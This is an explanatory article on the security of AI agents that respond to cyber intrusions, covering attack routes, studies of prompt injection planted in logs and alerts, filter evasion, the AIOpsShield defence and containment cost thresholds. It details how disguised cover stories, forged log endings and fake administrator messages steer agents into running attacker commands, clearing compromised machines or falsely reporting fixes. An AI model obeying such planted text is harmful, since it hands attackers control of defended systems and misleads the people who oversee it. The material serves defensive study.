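# Securing, updating and testing AI systems that respond to cyber intrusions

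## What an automated responder is and where it can be attacked

An automated responder is a system that investigates a suspected intrusion into a computer network and proposes or carries out the actions a human defender would take, such as cutting a machine off from the network, blocking an internet address or disabling a user account. Organisations began automating this work with simple scripts in the 2000s. Since about 2024 they have also used AI agents built on large language models, according to Addington's 2026 workshop paper, *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*.

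The responder works for a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. It has to read a lot of telemetry (the logs, alerts, metrics and traces that systems record about their own activity), and it needs enough privileges to shut other systems down. Both requirements make it a target. Some of the telemetry records what the attacker did, so the attacker chooses some of the words and signals the responder reads, and anyone who takes control of the responder gains its privileges.

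### The response loop

The example here is an intrusion that used React2Shell, a flaw from December 2025 in software that many websites run on. The flaw let outsiders execute commands on a web server without logging in. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* from CrowdStrike, a US security company, describes how one group linked to China used it. The group installed remote-control malware, downloaded a network scanner and ran a script that collected cloud credentials and looked for ways to move further in.

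Suppose this happens at a company with an automated responder. The first sign is a web server process that starts a download tool and fetches a file from an unfamiliar address. This triggers an alert from the endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each laptop and server and records its processes, files and network connections. Such an alert is realistic, since CrowdStrike's existing rules for this behaviour automatically caught many of the React2Shell intrusions.

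The responder then gathers evidence, mostly from a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. A SIEM collects logs from across the network in one place and compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*, 2025). Here the logs would show the odd web request that preceded the download, any other server that contacted the same address, and any cloud account the attacker used afterwards.

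The next step is diagnosis, in which the responder decides whether these facts amount to an intrusion, how far it has spread, and whether an innocent explanation fits better. Innocent explanations are common. When exploit code for another flaw, CopyFail, became public in April 2026, about 94% of the related events that CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours were testing based on that code. A responder that isolated every machine showing signs of the exploit would mostly have isolated testers' machines. Containing a legitimate machine, account or address in this way is called false containment.

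If the diagnosis is an intrusion, the responder acts to contain it, which means stopping it from spreading. In this case, the responder would isolate the web server, block the download address and revoke the credentials that the script copied. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform often issues the commands. It follows playbooks, which are predefined sets of actions for particular kinds of event, and connects to the firewalls and endpoint tools that carry out those actions.

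Recovery takes longer because someone has to remove the malware, patch the flaw, issue new credentials and reconnect the server. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* says that staff using its Defender products can release a contained device or re-enable an account once they have dealt with the risk and finished investigating. Many SOCs also record whether the alert was genuine, and that verdict may later be used to tune a rule or train a model.

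### Four kinds of responder

The oldest kind of automated responder still in wide use is the fixed playbook. A person writes the steps in advance, and the same alert always leads to the same action, which makes the system easy to inspect. But according to Addington, a playbook fails when an attack departs from the path its author expected.

A trained detector connected to automatic blocking replaces the handwritten trigger with a statistical model that has learned from examples of malicious and normal activity, though the response itself may remain simple. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption feature uses several types of model, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models. When the feature detects a human-operated attack on a device, it immediately contains the device and the user accounts on it without waiting for anyone's approval. Microsoft gives the security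 team the details during and after the process.

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error, usually in a simulated network, where they earn reward for outcomes such as keeping services running and the attacker out. They can in principle find sequences of actions that no playbook author would write. But what they learn is only as good as the simulation and the reward, and most work on them is still research.

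The fourth kind is the language-model agent. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model running in a loop. The model observes the current state, selects an action such as querying a log, carries it out, and reasons about the result to choose the next step. Unlike a playbook, it can investigate a case that nobody foresaw and read free text such as tickets and emails. The paper reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers and concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

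Commercial products mix these kinds, which makes deployment hard to count. In *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by the security vendor Darktrace, 67% of respondents said they use agentic AI. Dropzone AI (2026), which sells such agents, cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that stand-alone AI agents for SOCs have reached only 1% to 5% of their market. Part of the gap arises because Gartner counts AI assistants inside existing tools separately, at 20% to 50%. Darktrace also warns that some respondents may have misidentified the AI they own. Reinforcement learning is not among the seven types of AI in its survey, so the survey does not show how many organisations use it.

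The surveys agree more closely on how much authority the AI has. In the Darktrace survey, 14% said that AI in their SOC can act independently, 70% that it acts with human approval and 13% that it only recommends. Security chiefs reported independent action twice as often as threat analysts (18% against 9%), who are closer to the daily work. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that 39% of practitioners use AI for automated incident response, while only 7% of those with AI deployed call it fully autonomous. In 2026, then, the AI system usually investigates and a person approves its actions. But in one CrowdStrike product, customers can set the level of autonomy for each workflow, up to fully autonomous execution.

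### Why organisations automate

Security teams automate partly because of volume. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting service finds more than 14 million leads a day and sends its customers about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads. No human team could sort through that by hand. Smaller SOCs have a milder version of the same problem, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a flood of false alerts causes "alert fatigue", in which staff miss real incidents or get to them late. Another reason is cost, and Addington describes the economic promise of an AI agent as the work of a junior analyst at a fraction of the price.

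The other reason is speed. The usual measure is breakout time, the interval between an attacker's first access and the first move to another system inside the network. CrowdStrike (2026), in the announcement of its *Global Threat Report*, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. In one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes. This leaves an analyst little time to notice an alert, understand it and approve a response.

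Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response business, see a similar acceleration at an earlier stage. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one breaking in and another deploying the ransomware. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. A minor malware alert may therefore be the only warning before a serious attack.

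Some intruders move slowly, though. In the same investigations, the median time attackers spent inside a network before discovery rose from 11 to 14 days, and for espionage it was 122 days. Faster containment does little against an intruder who goes unnoticed for months, so the case for automatic action is strongest against ransomware and similar crime.

Speed matters before the break-in as well, in the interval between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation. The published figures look contradictory:

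| Source | What the clock measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Publication of the flaw to first evidence of exploitation, among flaws known to be exploited | Median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
| CrowdStrike, first half of 2026 | Release of public exploit code to observed exploitation | 88% within 48 hours |
| Mandiant, 2025 | Exploitation relative to the release of a patch | Estimated mean of minus 7 days |

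The VulnCheck figure, from Garrity (2026), *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, is the longest because it includes old flaws that attackers first exploited months or years after publication. CrowdStrike measures only from when working attack code is publicly available, and Mandiant's negative average means exploitation typically came before the patch. Garrity also found that 23% of the exploited flaws showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. No patching schedule is fast enough for those flaws, so the defender depends on catching the attacker after entry.

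### Five routes of attack

An attacker can attack a responder through the evidence it reads, the data it learns from, the supply chain for its software and models, its credentials, or its update channel. These routes differ mainly in what the attacker must already control.

Attacking the evidence requires the least access, because the attacker needs to control only some text or signal that a monitored system will record. Anyone who can send a request to a public website can do this. The web server in the React2Shell example would typically log the User-Agent, a line in which the visitor's browser identifies itself, and the sender can write anything there. Addington gives the example of a User-Agent containing an instruction for the agent to ignore its rules and whitelist the attacker's address. Telemetry injection means causing a system to record attacker-chosen text or signals that a responder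 will later read. If the text works on a language model as an instruction, it is also prompt injection. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to a failure to separate instructions from data. The other kinds of responder do not follow written instructions, but false signals can still mislead them. An attacker already inside the network might name a malicious machine "backup-server-01", or change a file's timestamp so that it falls within a scheduled update.

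An attacker can poison a responder by controlling some of the examples, labels, feedback or stored memory that it learns from. Poisoning usually takes longer than planting a false log entry, but it can affect every later decision. It can also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. Fixed playbooks do not learn, so attackers can poison them only through the people who tune them. Learning systems are harder to isolate from attackers because they need fresh evidence from real attacks, and attackers can supply part of that evidence. CrowdStrike's hunters, for instance, fed more than a million new detections and potential preventions back into the company's platform in a year.

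To attack a responder through its software and model supply, an attacker must control an upstream code library, model file, or connector between the model and its tools. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that a North Korea-linked group had planted a malicious package in 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. An organisation that assembles its own responder from public components inherits this risk. An attacker can also break in more directly, which needs only an unpatched flaw in the responder's software and a network path to it. Garrity found that security tools, including Splunk and Microsoft Defender, were among the categories that attackers exploited fastest in the first half of 2026, and suggests that this is because the tools have broad access.

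An attacker who controls a key, token or session that the responder uses, or the place that stores it, does not need to deceive the model. In a threat model, Addington treats the agent as a highly privileged user with access to the endpoint tools and the firewall, so an attacker with its credentials could isolate healthy machines or open the network to outsiders. The credentials may also be stored outside the organisation. Kutscher describes attackers who broke into software vendors, stole the access keys held there and used them to enter the vendors' customers' systems. An organisation whose responder is run by a vendor as a cloud service depends on that vendor's security in the same way.

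To use the update channel, an attacker must control a point from which the responder accepts new versions, such as the vendor's build system, the key that signs releases or an account that can publish detection rules. This route overlaps with the supply route, but here the malicious code reaches responders that are already running, often without any decision by the customer. CrowdStrike describes the same pattern in ordinary software packages, where attackers tamper with a legitimate package at its source and downstream systems automatically pull the bad version, which can reach hundreds of thousands of machines within hours. Defenders cannot simply slow the channel down, because they need it for emergencies. CrowdStrike, for example, deployed a detection for the CopyFail exploit within a day of its appearance. Microsoft validates new detectors and releases them in stages before broad rollout,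 so some customers have to wait for the new protection.

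## Deceiving the responder through logs and alerts

An attacker who cannot reach a responder's credentials or update channel can usually still write to the logs it reads, for example through the address requested from a web server, the name typed at a login prompt or the domain that malware looks up. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that delivering text this way takes the attacker no extra effort. Text planted in a web page or document has no effect unless somebody retrieves it, whereas a request that carries out an intrusion can also contain text meant to excuse it, and the defender's own systems store both.

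A responder cannot simply refuse to read text written by an attacker, because it may be evidence. In the React2Shell example, the attacker wrote the entire odd web request that preceded the download, and that request was one of the main clues.

### From a public interface to the model's input

Suppose a visitor to a website tries to log in with a username that does not exist. The application rejects the attempt and logs an error that includes the username, so that investigators can later see which accounts someone tried. A collector forwards the entry to the SIEM, which splits it into fields. If enough similar errors arrive, a rule raises an alert, and the responder queries the SIEM for the entries around it. The software that runs the model pastes the results into the model's input below its standing instructions, so the model receives the username and the instructions as plain text in one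 sequence.

*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into three zones: the untrusted raw telemetry, the semi-trusted SIEM, and the model, which is trusted but vulnerable. The paper describes the boundary between the SIEM and the model as the most critical, because the SIEM forwards the text of an entry along with the alert without analysing its meaning.

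Log fields are often long enough to hold an injection. A tester at LevelBlue, a managed security company, tried to log in to a Windows machine over the network with a made-up username and domain name of 120 characters each. The security log recorded all 240 characters, which the tester considered more than enough. Cloud storage has a similar weakness, because whoever uploads or requests a file chooses its name and a careful provider records that name exactly. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds that decoys, the fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, make the exposure worse. An intruder who can write to a decoy can put any text there and expect a defender to read it.

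Threat-intelligence feeds, which are shared lists of known malicious addresses and files, give attackers a second way to deceive the responder. Many SIEMs look up an address in such a feed and add its description to the alert. Gazani and colleagues describe an attacker who submits an address to a public feed and plants text in its description. The text has no effect until an unrelated event prompts a lookup of that address.

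### AIOpsDoom, an attack from outside

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) provides the most detailed test of this path. It targets agents for IT operations (AIOps), which diagnose faults in running software and then propose or carry out a repair. These agents closely resemble security responders because they read the same kinds of telemetry and can often run commands on the systems they look after.

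Earlier work assumed a much stronger attacker. Pasquini and colleagues cite two studies, by Molina-Markham and colleagues (2021) and Burbano and colleagues (2025), in which false signals steered network-defense agents trained by reinforcement learning. In both, the attacker had already broken into the network and held privileges there. The attacker in the new study has no privileged access and does not know which model the agent uses or whether a person reviews the agent's output.

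The attack tool, AIOpsDoom, begins with a crawler that browses the public site and lists every point that accepts input. A fuzzer, a program that sends deliberately malformed requests, then puts the attacker's text into every field it can safely change, including headers that a browser normally fills in automatically. It also requests pages that do not exist. These requests are meant to cause errors, which well-built applications record in detail. In one run against a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 pieces of telemetry that contained the attacker's text. The flood of errors also triggers an alert, which starts the agent and has it read the logs. In the experiments, triggering the alert took more than 100 errors within a minute.

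The planted text contains a false explanation of the errors that the attacker has just caused, followed by a repair that would make sense if the explanation were true. It gives the agent no open command. The researchers tried three repairs, all of which weaken the system: adding a software source that the attacker controls, going back to a version with a known security hole, and loosening a security setting. They call the technique "adversarial reward-hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies its objective without doing the intended job. Here the attacker supplies the shortcut by giving the agent, whose task is to find a cause and a fix, a ready-made version of both.

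In one worked example, the agent first looked at network and memory measurements and reached the web server's logs at its fifth step. There it found the false explanation in place of a username. The agent adopted the explanation even though no genuine log entry would contain repair advice there.

The full evaluation combined three test applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and the three harmful repairs. The researchers ran each of the 36 configurations five times on freshly installed machines. They counted a run as a success when the agent's final answer matched the repair the attacker wanted. Another model made that comparison, and a manual check of 20 runs found no mistakes. The attack succeeded in 90% of runs on average.

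The attack's success rate depended most on the application. It was 97% on the social network, 92% on an online shop and 82% on a hotel booking site, where an outsider could affect only records of web addresses. The encoding rules for web addresses garbled much of the planted text. At the online shop, only 5.5% of the fuzzer's requests on average left a trace in the telemetry, so a few entries can be enough. The attack succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against the older GPT-4o. The researchers also tested agents that inspect the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. The attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs with the combination of model and agent that had been hardest to fool.

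These numbers measure what the agents recommended, and in many organisations a person would still have to approve the repair. But the agents often made the false story harder for that person to detect by adding true details the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. The diagnosis would then seem to rest on inside knowledge of the system.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the false explanation with ten well-known explicit commands, such as "ignore your instructions". They used the configuration that had been easiest to attack and turned off the model provider's optional safeguards. None of the commands worked. The agent recognised an attack in 53.6% of these runs, sometimes proposing countermeasures, and ignored the text in another 42.9%. The delivery method and the harmful repair were unchanged, so the difference in results came from the framing.

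These results are limited evidence about security responders, because both models were old by late 2026 and the agents were looking for faults, whereas a responder expects an adversary. Pasquini and colleagues believe the attack would transfer readily to SOCs, but they did not test it there.

### Why the detectors missed it

Several companies sell or publish detectors that scan a model's input for prompt injection. Pasquini and colleagues tested their attack against Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and an academic method called DataSentinel, applying each detector to every line that the agent received. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel detected 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean input.

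The researchers attribute the failure to the difference in meaning between their text and a standard injection. A typical detector looks for attempts to override a model's instructions. A false remark about why a web server is failing makes no such attempt, and the same remark could be true on another day. To reject it, a detector would need accurate information about the server's state, which is what the agent is trying to find out.

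Log formatting can also hide an attack from filters. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, planted 32 attack texts in realistic cloud logs and passed them through commercial filters. Prompt Shields flagged one, Google's Model Armor flagged none, and Amazon's filter did not inspect data returned by tools. An open-source classifier caught one and also flagged a harmless entry. The filters detected the same texts without the log formatting. Shah attributes this to such classifiers having learned from bare commands, and says that timestamps, service names and error codes make the text look like routine operational material.

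Many filters check one log entry at a time, so an attacker can also try to evade them by splitting the planted text across several entries. The filter then checks each fragment separately, while the model reads them together. This worked 76.4% of the time in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

### Removing the outsider's words

Pasquini and colleagues therefore propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes all text an outsider could have written, without trying to judge whether it is malicious. They argue that this is practical in IT operations for three reasons. First, an application can produce only a limited set of log formats, which the defender can list in advance. Second, the entries have enough structure for software to separate the fixed parts from the variable ones. Third, the text that users supply rarely helps to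 explain a fault.

Before the agent goes into service, defenders set up AIOpsShield by running a harmless attack on their own system. The crawler and fuzzer from AIOpsDoom fill every input with a unique marker string. AIOpsShield then searches all the logs, measurements and traces for that marker, and each match reveals a field that outsiders can write to. For loosely structured entries, a language model writes a pattern to match the untrusted field, and AIOpsShield tests the pattern against random strings. The researchers still advise having a person check the patterns.

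Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield filters the telemetry before the agent reads it. When an entry matches a pattern, the tool replaces the untrusted part with a neutral label and a number, so an invented username might become "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can tell that one visitor caused fifty errors without reading anything the visitor wrote. Human staff can still read the raw logs.

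The setup produced 84 patterns for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. The defence had little effect on ordinary work. On 12 tasks involving genuine faults, each tried three times, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it.

The defence had mapped the application with the same fuzzer that the attack used, which makes its perfect score less impressive. A harder test would involve an attacker who finds an entry point that the fuzzer missed. Pasquini and colleagues consider that unlikely if the setup is thorough, because the defender can read the application's source code and the attacker usually cannot. They accept that some telemetry may have too little structure for any pattern to capture. The defence also does nothing about planted text that arrives by another route, such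 as a malicious tool that the agent uses. The patterns describe one version's log formats, so an organisation would presumably have to repeat the setup whenever the application changes.

A more basic difficulty in security work is that text written by the outsider is often the evidence of the intrusion. An attempt to slip database commands into a web form shows up in the text of the request, and a responder that sees only a label in place of that text cannot tell the attempt from a customer's typing error. The fault-finding tasks in the test involved wrongly configured ports and missing database users, so they do not show how much a security responder would lose by seeing only labels. A map of the public interface also does not cover an intruder who is already inside and can choose the names of files, processes and scheduled tasks.

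### Four other tests

Four more studies from 2026 vary the attacker, the model and the task. Two of them, *LogJack* and *Poisoning the Watchtower*, have come up already. The third is *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a Black Hat Asia 2026 talk in which Nakajima presented attacks on agents that examine a compromised computer for evidence. The fourth is Ghostjacking, which the Israeli start-up Tenet demonstrated at the DEF CON hacker conference on 9 August 2026. The most detailed account is SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*.

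| Study | Target | What the attacker needs | Size of test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima | Forensic agent, four models | Control of one Windows machine | 800 trials | 0% to 100%, by model and prompt |
| Shah | Cloud debugging agent, eight models | Any input that causes a logged error | 160 trials per model and prompt | 0% to 86.2% when the agent may make fixes |
| Pandey and Bhujang | Analyst's assistant without tools, one model | Traffic to a public service | 48 conditions, 120 malicious logs in each | 0% to 96%, by wording, task and defence |
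| Tenet, in SC Media | Coding agents linked to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry | A blocked request or an exposed key | Rate published for Cloudflare only | 90% |

Pandey and Bhujang give the clearest comparison of different wordings. They asked GPT-4o mini to label malicious log entries, summarise them and recommend a response. Overt commands never got a malicious entry labelled benign. Text that claimed to come from a SOC administrator or team leader succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no special protection. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by an official-looking verdict, changed only 17% of the labels but distorted 96% of the summaries. Most of those summaries left out the attack or played it down without calling the entry benign, so a check for only the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

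Shah found the same difference between crude and disguised text. GPT-4o resisted a blatant command in all five attempts but carried out a disguised one, which cited an invented company procedure, in all five. Devstral 2 ran a planted command that granted extra access rights. Its explanation was that the logs documented the solution.

Nakajima's results depart slightly from this pattern, because his planted text is a blunt order given in the name of a security administrator. He hides it in the settings of a scheduled task on the compromised machine, after closing brackets like those that end a data field in JSON, a common format for passing structured data between programs. The brackets make the order seem to the model to be outside the evidence. So a command can work if its apparent source is convincing. The false administrator, the forged end of a log and the invented diagnosis all give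 the model some reason to believe the text, which a bare "ignore your instructions" does not.

Ideas about which attacks work also go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings. It predicted that open commands would succeed 92% of the time on unprotected labelling, but the real figure was zero.

### The same attack under different instructions

Nakajima measured how often an agent could be made to report that a compromised machine was clean. He used four versions of the analyst's request, from a formal demand for an exact JSON report to a casual request for a quick impression.

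| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact JSON report | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

Changing the analyst's request moved the attack on Qwen3 from complete failure to complete success. Nakajima credits the formal request's strict format and fixed objective, which leave the model little room to depart from the task. But the formal request also set out the steps of the investigation and named the warning signs to look for, while the casual one asked for a single sentence. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

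Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that a fixed format alone is a weak protection. When they forced the output into a fixed form, the forged log ending still spoiled 38% of summaries. The false administrator attack succeeded more often against the fixed form (33%) than against a prompt that only marked the log fields as untrusted (15%). In their test the model chose from a few set answers, whereas Nakajima's required a report listing reasons and indicators. Having to cite evidence may protect the model more than having to fill in a form, though neither study tested this directly.

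Instructions about what the agent may do also affect how often it runs planted commands. When Shah told the agent to investigate and report but not to carry out fixes, seven of the eight models ran planted commands in fewer than 2% of trials, while Llama 3.3 ran them in 30%. Such an instruction protects the systems the agent could change, but its conclusions may still be wrong. Nakajima likewise found that restricting his agent's permissions stopped it from running the attacker's programs, but not from hiding evidence or blaming an innocent task.

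### Differences between models

Shah's study tests the widest range of models. When allowed to make fixes, Llama 3.3 issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Six of the eight models issued a planted command that would have given the attacker control of the machine. The test system intercepted all commands, so none took effect.

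The planted text may still affect a model that scores zero on this measure. Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 71.9% of trials but still issued a dangerous command of its own in 19.4%. It issued none on harmless logs, so the planted text probably caused these commands. The effect on Opus 4.6 is less clear, because it issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs (18%) than on malicious ones (15.6%). Llama issued them on 44% of the harmless logs, so some of its apparent susceptibility to injection is a general tendency to run whatever command it reads. Shah classified the commands with simple text patterns that he had not validated, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

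Ghostjacking shows why a good score on a fixed set of attacks gives little assurance of security. In the Cloudflare version, the attacker sends a request that the company's firewall is sure to block. The firewall logs the request word for word, including a header that contains a false security finding. Later, someone asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. The agent reads the false finding and tries to fix the supposed problem by changing the company's DNS records, which redirects its web and email traffic to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reports the problem as resolved.

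This worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that had never run a planted command word for word in Shah's test. The difference is probably due in part to the small sample and to the set-ups' different tools and definitions of success. Another likely reason is that Tenet could adjust its wording, whereas Shah's texts were fixed in advance. Tenet had one AI session write attacks on another, and SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept.

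The Datadog and Sentry versions use keys that websites commonly leave in public view, which let anyone submit a log entry or an error report. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. In the Sentry attack, Sentry's agent, Seer, reads the false report and includes the attacker's fix in its own findings. A coding agent then runs the fix because it trusts Seer's output. Any responder that splits its work between several agents could have the same weakness, since the second agent receives the advice with no sign that it came from outside.

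The number of exposed organisations is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. But the article's usage figures, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog, count customers, and most of the danger arises only when a customer connects an agent that can also make changes. Tenet identified at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, six of them in the Fortune 500. Tenet sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if the problem looks large. It reported its findings to the three platforms in June, and they fixed what they could, but Tenet says they cannot remove the underlying weakness on their own.

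None of these experiments used a company's real SOC. Production pipelines shorten, reformat and discard fields, which could disrupt planted text or make it more effective. For *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the same DEF CON, Seymour of Salesforce listed the attacker-controlled fields that survive entry into a production SIEM and tested whether text in each of them reaches and steers the agents behind it. The public abstract contains no success rates, and full results do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Attackers are already trying to plant such text. Nakajima cites a 2025 malware sample that contained instructions for an AI analyst to declare it clean.

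### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained their models more to resist injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The rates were 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, and 2.6% and 2.8% for two other recent Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The test did not cover log analysis. The AI Now Institute found that attackers could still take over coding agents running Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by spreading text through a software library's source code, and it warns against using such agents for cyber defence.

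The most recent evidence specific to security alerts comes from Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026). He simulated a large company's network and had two Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, decide which alerts to close and which to pass to an analyst. He instructed both models to treat every field as untrusted data. Planted commands had almost no effect, causing Flash-Lite to close one attack case and Gemini 4 to close none.

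Canale then let the attacker adapt. An AI model wrote text for the fields an attacker would control, was told only whether the alert was closed, and tried again. Against Flash-Lite, this hid 22% of the remaining attack cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, it hid 17% at the first attempt and still 17% after four. A fixed rule that let the responding model close only low-risk alerts, and only when it was very confident, cut the final figures to 30% for Flash-Lite and 8% for Gemini 4. The samples are small; 17% for Gemini 4 is about four of 24 cases. A real attacker would also seldom see the verdict so directly, but could guess it if their access survived.

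The texts that worked were cover stories. One claimed that the site's engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix, another made a command look like a routine health check, and a third cited a ticket number as justification. Telling a model to treat log fields as data does not help, because a cover story is data and the model still has to decide whether it is true. It can do that only by checking records the attacker did not write, such as the ticketing system's, to see whether the ticket exists.

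Even without text planted by the attacker, Flash-Lite mistakenly closed 19 of the 46 attack cases in Canale's tests, and Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28.

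## Wrong containment and self-inflicted outages

False containment occurs when a responder contains a legitimate target. It is the opposite of closing a genuine case, which lets the attacker carry on. If the target is a payment server or the company's login system, the outage can do as much harm as an attack. A responder can make this mistake unprompted, or an attacker can provoke it. Faulty updates and hijacked tools also cause outages, but false containment can happen without either, when a working responder acts on misleading evidence.

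### Allergy attacks

Researchers demonstrated the provoked version twenty years ago. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, were then spreading too fast for people to stop by hand, so several groups built automatic signature generators. These systems picked out network packets that seemed to come from a worm, extracted a pattern of bytes the packets shared, and blocked all later traffic containing that pattern.

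*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an outsider could choose the pattern that a firewall blocks. In an allergy attack, the outsider sends ordinary requests, such as requests for a company's home page, from machines that behave suspiciously. The signature generator turns the home page request into a worm signature, and the firewall then rejects real visitors.

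In a test, two machines attacked a signature generator called Autograph. Each machine first sent malformed connection requests, which failed. Autograph treated any machine with many failed connections as a scanner looking for victims, and treated everything it sent afterwards as suspect. The machines then sent the web request that the attacker wanted to block.

Autograph also kept a list of harmless patterns that it would never block. To make the test harder, Chung and Mok put their target requests on that list in advance. They got around the list by sending random fragments of the requests, some of which straddled two listed patterns and so matched neither. When the fragments were long enough for Autograph to use, at least 80% of rounds produced a signature that blocked the target page. Many of the signatures would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer. The researchers fed Autograph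 recorded attack traffic without the background noise of a live network. They expected to overcome that noise by using 20 machines instead of two, with each repeating its requests four times as often.

A system can discard any new signature that matches a sample of normal traffic, but this check fails when the attacker targets traffic that does not exist yet. For example, news sites often put the date in a page's address, so an attacker can cause the system to create a signature today that will block next week's pages, and no sample of past traffic will reveal the problem. In follow-up work in 2007, Chung and Mok found that attacks designed to defeat this check could block between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google.

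Chung and Mok traced the weakness to generators that never checked whether the blocked bytes played any part in how a worm works. A modern responder considers far more context, but outsiders can still create some of the evidence it uses. Someone who repeatedly enters wrong passwords for the finance director's account makes the account look under attack. A responder that disables accounts on this evidence alone will lock the director out.

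Manual approval would catch some of these errors. Chung and Mok objected that it loses the speed that justified automation, and that administrators would switch off a system that needed a manual check for every signature. An automatic responder therefore needs a rule for how much evidence it needs before acting.

### How sure a responder should be

Let p be the probability that the target is compromised, C the cost of containing it wrongly, and L the loss from failing to contain a real compromise. Containing the target costs (1 − p)C on average, because the cost arises only if the target was legitimate. Leaving it alone costs pL on average. Containment is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

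p > C / (C + L)

The rule assumes that a justified containment does no harm of its own and is fully effective. If isolating the machine would prevent only half of the loss, L should be halved, which raises the threshold.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 alerts, of which 5 come from real intrusions. It flags 99% of the real ones and 1% of the rest. On average it flags 4.95 real alerts and 99.95 harmless ones, so only about 4.7% of the flagged alerts are real. This share is small despite the detector's low error rates because harmless alerts outnumber real ones by almost 2,000 to one.

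Suppose that wrongly isolating a server costs $20,000 and failing to isolate a compromised one costs $180,000. The threshold is 20,000 / 200,000, or 10%, so a flag alone does not justify containment. Isolating every flagged server would cause about $2 million of needless disruption to prevent about $890,000 of losses.

The answer depends on the machine. If wrongly isolating an ordinary laptop costs $2,000 and L stays the same, the threshold falls to about 1.1% and the same flag justifies containment. With these figures, a flag is enough whenever a mistake would cost less than about $8,900. This is why one confidence setting for a whole network makes little sense, and why some organisations exempt critical machines from automatic containment.

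A responder can also investigate before it decides. Suppose a second check confirms 80% of the real intrusions among the flagged alerts and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless ones. A confirmed alert is then about 28% likely to be real, well above the server's threshold. Suppose also that the delay adds $30,000 to the loss from a real intrusion.

| Policy for a flagged server | Average cost per alert |
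|---|---|
| Isolate at once | $19,100 |
| Ignore | $8,500 |
| Check, then isolate if confirmed | $4,700 |

Checking wins here even though it gives the intruder more time. With faster attackers or a weaker check, it might not.

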